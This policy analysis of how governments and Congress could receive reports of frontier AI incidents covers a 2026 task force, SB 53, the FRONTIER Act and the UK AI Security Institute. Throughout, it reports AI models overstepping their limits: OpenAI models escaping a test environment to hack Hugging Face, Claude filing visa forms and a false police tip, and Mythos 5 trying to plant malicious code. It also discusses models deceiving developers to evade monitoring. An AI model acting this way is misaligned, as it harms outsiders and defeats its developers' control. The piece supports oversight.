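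The Philadelphia case shows why it matters when such a deadline starts. The two months included the time before Anthropic noticed the tip and any time it then took to tell the police. If a rule gave companies three days from discovery, a company that rarely checked its test records could take months to report without breaking it. A better rule would also say how often companies must check. If they had to review the records of every internet-connected test within a week and report problems within three days of finding them, the police would have heard within ten days.

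Anthropic told the public about these incidents itself, and its rivals may have had similar ones that they haven't found or disclosed. Punishing the first company to come forward could lead the others to look less carefully for their own. The warning about delays would work better if the task force treated prompt reports more leniently than late ones.

### What the reporting system would cover

Michael's job is to design a more regular arrangement. The White House says companies should give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safeguards, for example by disguising a request for weapons help as part of a novel.

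These categories leave a lot open to interpretation. Breaches and jailbreaks are mainly things that outsiders do to a company or its model, but the visa applications and the false tip were things that a model did to other people, and neither was clearly a hack. They might count only as "other issues", although they led officials to demand the reports.

Jailbreaks raise the opposite problem because they are common. Suppose a company's models handle 200 million conversations a day and users get past the safeguards in one in a million. A duty to report each success would produce 200 reports a day from that company alone, most of them about trivial matters. Michael could limit the duty to new methods that work reliably and unlock dangerous help. That would cut the number sharply, but companies would have to judge what is dangerous, and they might disagree.

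The list also omits large advances in ability, the events that matter most for tracking frontier AI. If a developer trained a model that could take over a well-defended network, and nobody stole or misused it, there would be no incident to report. The government might still hear about the model through the voluntary pre-release review, but the developer could use it internally for months before planning a release.

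The published descriptions do not name the office that would receive the reports. "The government" could mean Michael's staff at the Pentagon, the DNI's office, CAISI or whichever agency an incident affected. The choice would determine who else sees the reports. CAISI could probably share a report easily with other civilian agencies, but an intelligence agency might classify its copy once it added information from a secret source.

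The descriptions do not mention Congress either, or set a time limit, a penalty for failing to report, or any duty to publish. Nguyen recommends that the companies and the task force agree on joint procedures for major incidents. He cites an OpenAI incident that compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A good procedure for such a case would cover the victim as well as the government, since the victim has to secure its own systems.

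It is also uncertain who would run the system after February 12, when the task force is scheduled to close. Unless Trump extends the task force or gives its work to a permanent agency, companies may be left with instructions to report to a body that no longer exists.

### The December deadlines

The September accord had no dates. On December 3, the force's leaders met representatives of the six companies and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the list from a White House statement:

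| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises |

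The agreement remains a "nonbinding accord", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. The board meeting is only something to "aim" for. Companies must hire auditors by a set date, but the audits have no deadline for completion. The task force will therefore probably write its own report in February without any completed audits.

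The dates are still an improvement, because anyone can check on January 1 whether a company has announced its plan, and a journalist can ask for the name of its auditor. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is good. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a small firm and giving it little access to its models.

Curi reports that Kupor and other officials argue the promises have more legal force than they appear to. They think outside audits and direct reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. If an auditor tells a board that the company's controls do not work, and the company assures investors that they do, shareholders or the SEC could sue for fraud. This puts real pressure on publicly traded companies such as Meta and Nvidia. But securities law protects investors from misleading statements, so a company could avoid trouble by saying very little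 about its controls.

The FTC could also act if a company made false public promises about safety, because the law forbids deceptive business practices. Ferguson would then be enforcing an accord that his own task force supervises. The government has informal leverage too. After the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June, some companies may take a voluntary deadline seriously, though others may expect that Trump would not punish all six at once.

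### Intelligence chief or presidential adviser?

The Senate Intelligence Committee held Clayton's confirmation hearing on July 15, according to a photo caption in the Associated Press report. That was 81 days before Trump gave him the AI job, so senators could not ask how he would supervise a safety accord that did not yet exist, or whether he would testify about it. The new role did not require a second confirmation.

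By law, the DNI heads the intelligence community and is the President's principal adviser on intelligence. Clayton's third role, leading the AI task force, is harder to classify because he reports on AI to Trump and Wiles, as a White House aide would. Congress expects Senate-confirmed officials to appear when asked, but presidents of both parties have often refused to let close aides testify about their advice. Clayton could discuss the NSA's budget at a hearing but decline to discuss the task force on the ground that his work on it is confidential advice to the President.

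Section 502 of the National Security Act requires the DNI to keep the intelligence committees informed of "intelligence activities". Administration lawyers could reasonably say that agreeing on audit dates with Meta is not an intelligence activity, even if the DNI does it. They could cite the Justice Department's 2019 opinion on the Ukraine whistleblower, which limited the term to intelligence work under the DNI's supervision. The FTC and the personnel office do no such work. A committee could answer that Clayton chairs the task force and probably relies on his intelligence staff, so at least the staff's work falls under his supervision.

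The answer would probably vary with the content of each report from a company:

- A developer says a foreign intelligence service has stolen one of its models. The FBI and the NSA would investigate, which is counterintelligence. The committees should learn of any significant operation that follows, though section 502 sets no number of days.
- A developer says its test model has filed false forms with a federal agency. If there is no foreign connection, the force might send the case to the Justice Department. The intelligence committees would have little claim to hear about it.
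- A developer volunteers that an unreleased model can now break into well-defended networks. The chief of US intelligence would know something important about frontier AI, but no intelligence agency would have collected it, and no law would clearly require him to tell Congress promptly.

In the third case, the committees could rely on the DNI's broader duty to provide "national intelligence" to Congress, but section 609 of the Senate bill would remove most of the basis for that argument. Senators drafted the section to keep intelligence officials out of domestic affairs, but it could make it harder for senators to find out about a DNI's existing domestic activities.

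The committees also authorize the money for intelligence activities, which gives them another way to press for answers. If the administration says the task force does not carry out intelligence activities, the committees can ask why intelligence employees are working for it and which budget their pay comes from. They could also add a reporting duty that names the task force to the next authorization act, so that the duty would apply whether or not the task force's work counts as intelligence activities.

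### Which committee should oversee AI?

The task force's leaders normally answer to different committees. Michael answers to the armed services committees and Clayton to the intelligence committees. Ferguson deals mostly with the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Kupor with the committees on government operations. If the Justice Department prosecutes anyone, the judiciary committees will take an interest too. A member of Congress trying to find out what happened to one company's incident report might have to go through four or five committees, and each official could say that a colleague was responsible.

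A letter to Clayton on November 17 shows how blurred the lines have become. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, signed it with Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. They wrote to him as DNI, at his office in Virginia, but about protecting websites, banks and hospitals. The letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, gives four reasons for urgency:

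- In October, AI had found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in PHP, software that millions of websites use. Governments and companies took sites offline to fix them.
- Large American banks had found unauthorized AI agents in customers' accounts, and sometimes could not tell whether the customer had sent the agent.
- Cyberattacks on companies and financial institutions in Japan had led to large data breaches.
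- In a test by the AI company Cohere, a Chinese Qwen model had tried to connect to a server in China without authorization. The senators noted that this did not prove malicious intent.

They asked the task force to organize a national competition in which companies and laboratories would use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software. It would measure how much AI can shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting people from it. They also wanted security standards for the AI agents used in this work, since an agent with permission to repair software can also damage it. Most of the tasks would go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, neither of which belongs to the intelligence community.

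Cantwell and Rounds asked for a plan that would assign responsibilities, set measurable milestones, and identify the money and legal powers it required. They did not ask for regular reports to Congress or mention the intelligence committees. They seem to have treated Clayton as the person in the government most able to get things done on AI, regardless of his title. That is understandable, but if the plan fails, it is not obvious which committee should summon him.

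*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes a single committee of members from both chambers. The Center is most worried about AI systems that carry out AI research themselves, a danger it considers serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A single committee could question Clayton, Michael and Ferguson together and compare their answers. It could also build a staff who understand AI, which few committees have the resources to do for one topic among many.

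Congress tried something similar with nuclear energy. From 1946 to 1977, a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled nearly all civilian and military nuclear matters. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase that now appears in section 502. The committee became very knowledgeable, but critics thought it became too fond of nuclear power, and Congress eventually divided its work among other committees. A joint AI committee that depended on six companies for information could similarly become too friendly with them.

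The commerce committees could object to a new committee because they would not want to lose control over bills about technology companies. The intelligence committees could argue that letting more people read the intelligence would make leaks more likely, and that a new committee would need cleared staff and secure rooms before it could read anything useful. Current laws also require reports to go to named committees, so the agencies could keep sending AI intelligence to those committees until Congress changed the laws. Both chambers would also have to agree on the new committee's membership and powers. That could take several months, which would be a harmful delay if the danger is as urgent as the Center for American Progress believes.

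Congress could get some of the benefit sooner by requiring that the same report go to all the committees concerned. The twice-yearly report on Iran's nuclear program already goes to ten committees. A similar report on the task force could include the number of incidents, how long companies took to report them, and what officials did in response. No committee would have to give up jurisdiction. But a common report would not create a group of members who work mainly on AI, and the House and Senate might still ask Clayton the same questions at six separate hearings.

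### Should the DNI lead the force?

Having the DNI lead the task force has some practical advantages. When a developer reports an attack, Clayton can ask the NSA whether it has seen the same attackers elsewhere, and the answer may be in classified files that the FTC can't open. He can also take a warning straight to the President. His analysts struggle to compare unreleased American models with the best Chinese ones because of limits on collecting intelligence about American firms, but they could do so if the companies told him how good their models are.

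Those limits are also the main reason for concern. The agencies can accept what a company offers, but a company may not feel free to refuse an official who has warned it about delays and whose colleagues can bring a case against it. Voluntary reports could then give the DNI information that his agencies would have struggled to collect. Some of it might concern ordinary people, because a useful report of a jailbreak would include what the user typed, and many users are Americans. The reports would need rules on removing names and on how long agencies may keep the data.

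Intelligence agencies also have a conflict of interest over security flaws, because they may want to use a flaw that a company reports, such as a way to make a foreign developer's model reveal private data. The NSA, which the DNI oversees, takes part in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where officials decide whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret. A company might report less if it suspected that officials would keep its discoveries for their own use.

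Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. Intelligence officials routinely classify information, often for good reasons, but the public has a stronger claim to know about accidents at an American company than about a source in a foreign laboratory. The Philadelphia police, for example, needed to know that the murder tip was false, but not how the NSA tracks foreign hackers.

Most of the advantages do not depend on the DNI leading the task force. Nguyen, who has worked inside the NSA, proposes a "national security bridge" between the agencies and the companies' self-regulatory body. It would run through an institution that already tests AI, such as Sandia National Laboratories or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. A civilian official could receive the incident reports and send the DNI those that involve foreign threats, and the DNI could send back any classified information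 the official was cleared to see. The DNI's direct access to the President would be harder to replace, since few Commerce Department officials have it.

The arrangement might work well under Clayton, who knows about audits and whom both camps seem to trust. But no law defines the job, so it could change completely with the next DNI, or end in February. A statute could set who receives the reports and how soon Congress sees them, while still letting officials revise the list of reportable events. That would partly answer Kupor's objection that fixed rules become obsolete.

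## Bills that would make AI developers report incidents

The task force's planned reporting system relies on a voluntary accord. Congress could instead require developers to report incidents to a civilian agency. The government would then learn about unreleased American models, about which the intelligence agencies have little power to collect information. California already has such a law, and members of Congress have proposed several federal ones. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

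### California's law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

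Most incidents would not have to be reported under California's SB 53. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to tell the state that a foreign intelligence service had stolen the best model in the country unless someone was killed or hurt. Catastrophic harm also counts, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The only kind of incident that counts without injury or damage is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

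Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but it does not have to. California's public records law does not apply to the reports.

The office does not have to give any totals until its first yearly report, which is due at the start of 2027 and will be anonymized. Companies disclosed in 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems in July and that Claude had filed visa applications and a false police tip. Nobody is known to have been injured in these incidents, so SB 53 probably did not require reports on them unless the models had also deceived their developers. A total of zero would therefore be weak evidence that there were few incidents in 2026.

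### The FRONTIER Act's four triggers

The main federal proposal would remove the injury requirement. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 with four cosponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, but not to the Intelligence Committee. The bill grew out of a broader June draft that would also have protected whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill shortened the deadline for developers to report an incident from the draft's 15 days to 72 hours.

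The July version, which its sponsors revised in November, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the reports. Any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, alters them or copies them out. Nobody has to be hurt, and the thief need not be foreign.
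2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The bill defines such a risk by the possibility of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model must have given help with a weapon that was not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
3. The developer loses control of the model.
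4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Tests designed to provoke deception don't count, and the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The third trigger will probably cause the most argument because the bill doesn't define loss of control, though drafters could settle this in a sentence. On a narrow reading, a developer has lost control only if it can no longer stop the model. Anthropic could stop Claude at any time, so the false police tip would not count. On a broad reading, a developer loses control whenever a model acts outside the limits set for it, so most of the actions Anthropic disclosed in October could qualify.

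The threshold of 10^26 operations is a bigger problem. The U.S. House bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as original training, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that level. If one of those models escaped its developer's control, the developer would not have to report it. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Allowing only increases made sense when the worry was that ordinary models would soon exceed the threshold, but with better algorithms, developers can also train dangerous models below it.

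### How the 72 hours would run

The reporting period would start when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Suppose an engineer sees at 9 a.m. on Monday that a test model has logged in to a stranger's server. If that is enough for a reasonable belief that the company has lost control of the model, the report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if managers are still discussing what counts as losing control. This is stricter than the Iranian notice, where the 48 hours don't start until the DNI makes a finding.

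The bill does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. A company could argue that it "learned" of an incident when its safety team did, not when one engineer saw the log. The bill also does not specify how often a company must check its logs.

The first report could be short, but it would have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, and state whether the event involved internal use of the model. The developer could amend it later, and the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after passage to set up a confidential reporting channel, which members of the public could also use.

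If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Missing either deadline could cost up to $1 million, and each additional day counts as a separate violation.

### Reports outside the 72-hour rule

The four triggers, like the task force's list, leave out large advances in ability, so a developer that kept a dangerous model under control would not have to file an incident report.

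Two other duties in the bill would partly cover this. First, developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. A developer could agree on a different schedule with the Under Secretary.

Second, developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed outside assessor. The assessor would report at least every six months. It would also have to report within seven days of determining that "emergent model capabilities" had invalidated an earlier favorable finding. If the assessor thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

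The seven-day report is the bill's closest equivalent to an urgent notification of an AI advance. It would come from an assessor with access to the company's records and staff, so it would not rely on inferences from satellite images. But it would go only to the developer, the Under Secretary and any state attorney general who signed up for it, and probably only a handful of companies are large enough to need an assessor.

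Congress would receive much less. By January 1, 2028, and every year after, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President anonymized totals of the incidents, leaving out trade secrets and anything that could harm national security. Members would get prompt details only if the Secretary of Commerce ordered a developer to suspend or restrict a model. The Secretary would then have three days to send the order and the reasons for it, with a classified annex if necessary, to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers, but would not have to send them to the intelligence committees.

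### The other federal proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give this work to the Department of Homeland Security. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to stop their models, report certain incidents, and preserve evidence such as the model's weights. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the DNI, the department could order a company to slow or shut down a model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A threshold based on cost covers expensive models regardless of how many operations they used, but it leaves out cheap ones.

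The table compares these two bills with the law already in force:

| | SB 53 (California) | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Catastrophic harm; theft of weights or loss of control that injures someone; deception of the developer | Catastrophic harm; any unauthorized access to weights; any loss of control; deception of the developer | "Certain incidents" |
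| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, and 24 hours to police if lives are at imminent risk | Not in Lieu's announcement |
| Receiving agency | California Office of Emergency Services | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security |
| Role of the DNI or NSA | None | None | DHS consults the DNI on emergency orders |
| What goes to Congress | Nothing required; the state legislature gets yearly totals | Yearly totals to Congress; emergency orders to the commerce and judiciary committees in three days | Not in Lieu's announcement |
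| What the public sees | Yearly totals | Final emergency orders and redacted audits, but no incident reports | Not in Lieu's announcement |

A third House bill, introduced on June 25, would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such a duty would cover models that are dangerous but well controlled, which the FRONTIER Act's triggers miss. However, it would be as hard to define as any other capability trigger.

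In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and would bar developers that refused to take part from releasing their models. Officials would see test results themselves instead of waiting for a company to report an accident. But because the ban applies to release, the government would have less power over a model that a company uses only internally.

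On November 19, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a broader bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require incident reports and safety frameworks, and would let states adopt stronger rules. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would override state laws on incident reporting, including the provisions in SB 53. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) does not specify what would trigger a report, when it would be due or which agency would receive it. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text.

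Like the intelligence bills, these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Who would have heard about the July 2026 incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had got out of a test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Hugging Face had published its own account five days before OpenAI's disclosure.

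Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control, assuming the models had used more than 10^26 operations. Two models leaving a test and breaking into someone else's computers is about as clear a case as the drafters could expect, although OpenAI might have argued that it could still switch them off. The exception for tests would not have applied, because it covers only the deception trigger.

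Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning the facts. If it first learned them from Hugging Face, the 72 hours would have started then. Hugging Face could also have reported through the public channel, though the Under Secretary must review only reports from developers. State attorneys general who had signed up would have received a copy. Because OpenAI is almost certainly large enough to need a licensed assessor, the Under Secretary could have ordered a special assessment of what went wrong.

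If the act had already been in force, with reports due each January 1, Congress might not have learned of the July incident until more than five months later, as part of an anonymous total. The three-day notice would have applied only if the Secretary of Commerce had issued an emergency order, which requires an imminent risk of mass casualties or of a billion dollars in damage. Public accounts of the incident don't suggest a risk that severe.

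The Kill Switch Act would presumably have required OpenAI to report this incident to the Department of Homeland Security, since Lieu presented the bill as a response to it. The report might then have reached the department's own intelligence office quickly. The DNI would have had a formal role only if the department had considered an emergency order. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report anything to California.

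Neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 53 would have given the intelligence committees a clear right to be notified promptly. The DNI's general duty to keep them informed would probably have helped only if the FBI or the NSA had suspected foreign involvement and opened an operation.

Members of every committee could read the accounts that Hugging Face and OpenAI published in July, so Congress learned more, and sooner, than the FRONTIER Act would have required. The act's advantage is that it doesn't depend on a company choosing to publish, or on the victim being another technology company that notices and writes about the intrusion. But its incident reports would be confidential, and some companies might decide that filing one was enough and stop publishing.

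After the incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, also wanted to expand it by adding language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A reporting requirement lets officials know that a model has got out, but it doesn't make the developer build a better test environment.

### What developers know and spies do not

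Developers know things about American AI that the intelligence agencies could rarely collect lawfully. They know which models they have trained but not released, how those models behave in tests, and when one has ignored its instructions. They also learn these things first, whereas an intelligence agency might learn of a loss of control weeks later, if at all.

AI that speeds up AI research is another example. The main evidence is how fast a company's own staff and models are working, which is recorded internally. METR could review Anthropic's figures in November only because Anthropic agreed. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary a legal right to some of this information through the quarterly summaries, but only where the developer's assessment treats faster research as a catastrophic risk. A company that considered it a commercial success might leave it out. If Congress wants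 to follow this subject, it should ask for the information explicitly, for example by requiring developers to report how much of their research AI carries out.

Reporting requirements would work much less well for foreign laboratories. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could in principle include a Chinese company with American customers. But the US government would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to let a leading laboratory tell the US Commerce Department about a stolen or uncontrollable model. Congress still needs the CIA, the NSA and people who test released models for information about these laboratories.

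A company may also conceal an incident. The FRONTIER Act's ban on misleading statements covers the public reports that accompany new models, not incident reports, although it is already a federal crime to lie knowingly to a government agency. Not reporting the incident at all would be easier than lying about it. An employee could report a hidden incident through the public channel, but could lose their job for doing so, because the July text dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. Restoring them would probably encourage honest reporting as much as higher fines would.

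Finally, a company cannot report a theft it hasn't noticed. An intelligence agency might notice first, for example if the NSA found an American model's weights on a foreign server. If the NSA then warned the company, the company would have enough facts to start the 72-hour reporting period, and its report would go to the Commerce Department and possibly to several state attorneys general. The NSA might hesitate to warn a company if information from the warning could reach all of those offices. A short exemption for facts that come from classified warnings, with a separate report to the intelligence committees, would deal with this.

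The triggers also leave out distillation, which doesn't involve access to a model's weights, so even the large campaigns that US agencies described in September 2026 would not count as critical safety incidents.

### Trade secrets

The U.S. House of Representatives text partly addresses the objection companies can raise that an incident report may reveal how they train a model or defend their networks. The reports are confidential, the Under Secretary must restrict them to people with a specific need to know, and the yearly totals for Congress leave out trade secrets. When developers redact their public safety reports, they must explain why and give the Under Secretary the unredacted versions. This is an improvement on the situation in November 2026, when Anthropic could withhold the redacted parts of METR's report from a committee of the British Parliament.

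The bill exempts the outside assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets citizens request federal records, but it does not exempt incident reports. The general exemption for confidential business information would probably cover most of them, but a company might have to argue each time that it applies. Congress could add an exemption for incident reports without reducing its own members' access to them.

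The protections also limit what legislators learn. If only a few companies report incidents, and the yearly totals omit their names and anything sensitive, members may be told little beyond the number of incidents. Commercial secrecy is a good reason not to publish a report online, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that already reads far more dangerous secrets about foreign weapons.

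### Too many reports?

A broad trigger could send the Under Secretary too many trivial reports. The number would depend on how often models misbehave. Suppose five developers each run a million automated tests a month, and in one test in 100,000 the model does something that counts as loss of control. They would send 50 reports a month, or 600 a year. If each took an analyst two days to review, the office would need 1,200 days of work a year, or about six analysts. At one test in 1,000, there would be 60,000 reports a year, and the office would need more than 500 analysts.

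So the objection is serious only if misbehavior is common or the definition is very loose. A bill could let developers group minor incidents with the same cause into a monthly report, and keep the 72-hour deadline for cases where a model affects someone outside the company. The July incident would still have needed an urgent report, and so would the false tip to the Philadelphia police if the rule covered smaller models. A large number of reports would also be informative, because a tenfold rise in one company's total after it released a new model, for example, would give officials a reason to investigate.

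Frequent reports could tempt developers to train models to hide misbehavior, because a model that escapes only when nobody is watching leads to fewer reports. The fourth trigger, on deception, addresses this danger, but developers can report only the deception they detect.

### Could the Commerce Department handle it?

The Under Secretary would be a fairly weak official. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the person without Senate confirmation, and the bill gives the office no subpoena power and no money beyond registration fees meant to cover the cost of the register. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the Under Secretary's power to write rules as "narrow". The Under Secretary could order an assessor, who has a right of access to records and staff, to look into an incident at one of the largest developers, but for a smaller developer would have little more than the developer's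 own account.

Giving the reports to an intelligence agency would solve some of these problems, because the NSA has the money, secure computers and technical staff. But it would raise the same concerns about domestic spying and undisclosed flaws as the DNI's leadership of the task force. Homeland Security and the Energy Department are possible compromises. The Energy Department's laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons, though their staff know less about AI companies than CAISI's testers do.

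A simpler option would be to leave the reports with Commerce and add a few duties to share them. The Under Secretary could have seven days to send the DNI any report with signs of foreign involvement, and to send the intelligence committees a summary of any theft of weights or loss of control. CAISI's testers could help judge how serious each case is. The bill already lists the committees that receive emergency orders, and adding the two intelligence committees would take one line.

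## Britain: a public testing institute and a parliamentary intelligence committee

Britain has given much of the work of tracking frontier AI to the AI Security Institute, a civilian body that publishes many of its findings. A parliamentary committee oversees the intelligence agencies and must clear its reports with the Prime Minister. Members of Parliament (MPs) can therefore read a good deal about what the best models can do, but they have no clear legal right to be told quickly.

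### The AI Security Institute

The British government founded the institute in 2023 to test models for dangerous abilities. Its closest American counterpart is CAISI, in the Commerce Department. The institute's web page for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That may be out of date, because the House of Commons now has a committee for a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, whose name suggests a merger. Either way, the institute is part of a civilian department and is not an intelligence agency.

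The institute cannot demand a model, so it tests what developers agree to provide. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that this arrangement does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action if the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) says the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If it became a regulator, companies might voluntarily share less with it, and most of the leading ones are outside British jurisdiction.

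The institute's main public link to the intelligence agencies is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications and is Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The NCSC advises companies and the public on defending their networks, so it publishes far more than the rest of GCHQ. NCSC experts help the institute design realistic tests. According to the case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the NCSC also runs a cyber coordination center with the science department, which is trying out frontier models in the government's defenses. Outsiders cannot tell how much classified information GCHQ gives the institute.

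### The December 2026 test

The AI Security Institute measures models' hacking ability partly with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts.

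The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It has stronger defenses than The Last Ones, and the builders did not deliberately leave a way in. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results for three OpenAI models:

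| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range to hold for much longer.

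Twelve runs are a small sample, but enough to show that the success was not luck. If the runs were independent and each had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be at least 78 percent for all 12 to succeed more than one time in 20.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out three important limits of the test. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released version. No security team was watching the network, although in a typical run a real one would have had about 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. A setup error also gave the model a head start, so it is harder to know how it would have done from the intended starting point. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, though, the error can't explain why the newer models did so much better.

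### What publication gains and costs

An MP can quote these results in a debate, hand them to an adviser, or ask an outside expert whether they are sound. Senator Durbin could do none of this with the 2002 Iraq estimate. The institute also published the test's limits with the result, whereas the CIA's white paper left out many of the doubts. Companies with weak networks could read the findings too, and an NCSC post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), told them on the same day to respond.

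Agencies keep intelligence estimates secret mainly to protect their sources. This reason hardly applies when the developer has supplied the model, though it would if GCHQ had secretly obtained a Chinese one.

Publication still has risks. Criminals and hostile states learn roughly what such an attack costs once someone has removed the safeguards, though this probably added little here, since OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability. A larger worry is that companies may stop offering models to an institute that publishes embarrassing results. The December report offers little evidence on this, because the institute agreed with OpenAI's rating. A finding that OpenAI disputed would be a better test of the institute's independence.

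The public also learned the result fairly late. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release, and published the result 18 days after the last test, when the model had been on sale for about two weeks. The government may have known sooner, but other organizations could not use the result to prepare before the launch.

The institute has also disclosed its own failures. Between July 25 and 28, AI agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of its 122 cybersecurity test runs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. The most serious was an attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project. The institute had let the agents use the open internet. It told the public on August 4, a week after the last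 of these actions, whereas the Philadelphia police waited two months to hear about Claude's false tip. But the incident also means that a body with privileged access to dangerous models needs someone to check its work.

### The Five Eyes warning

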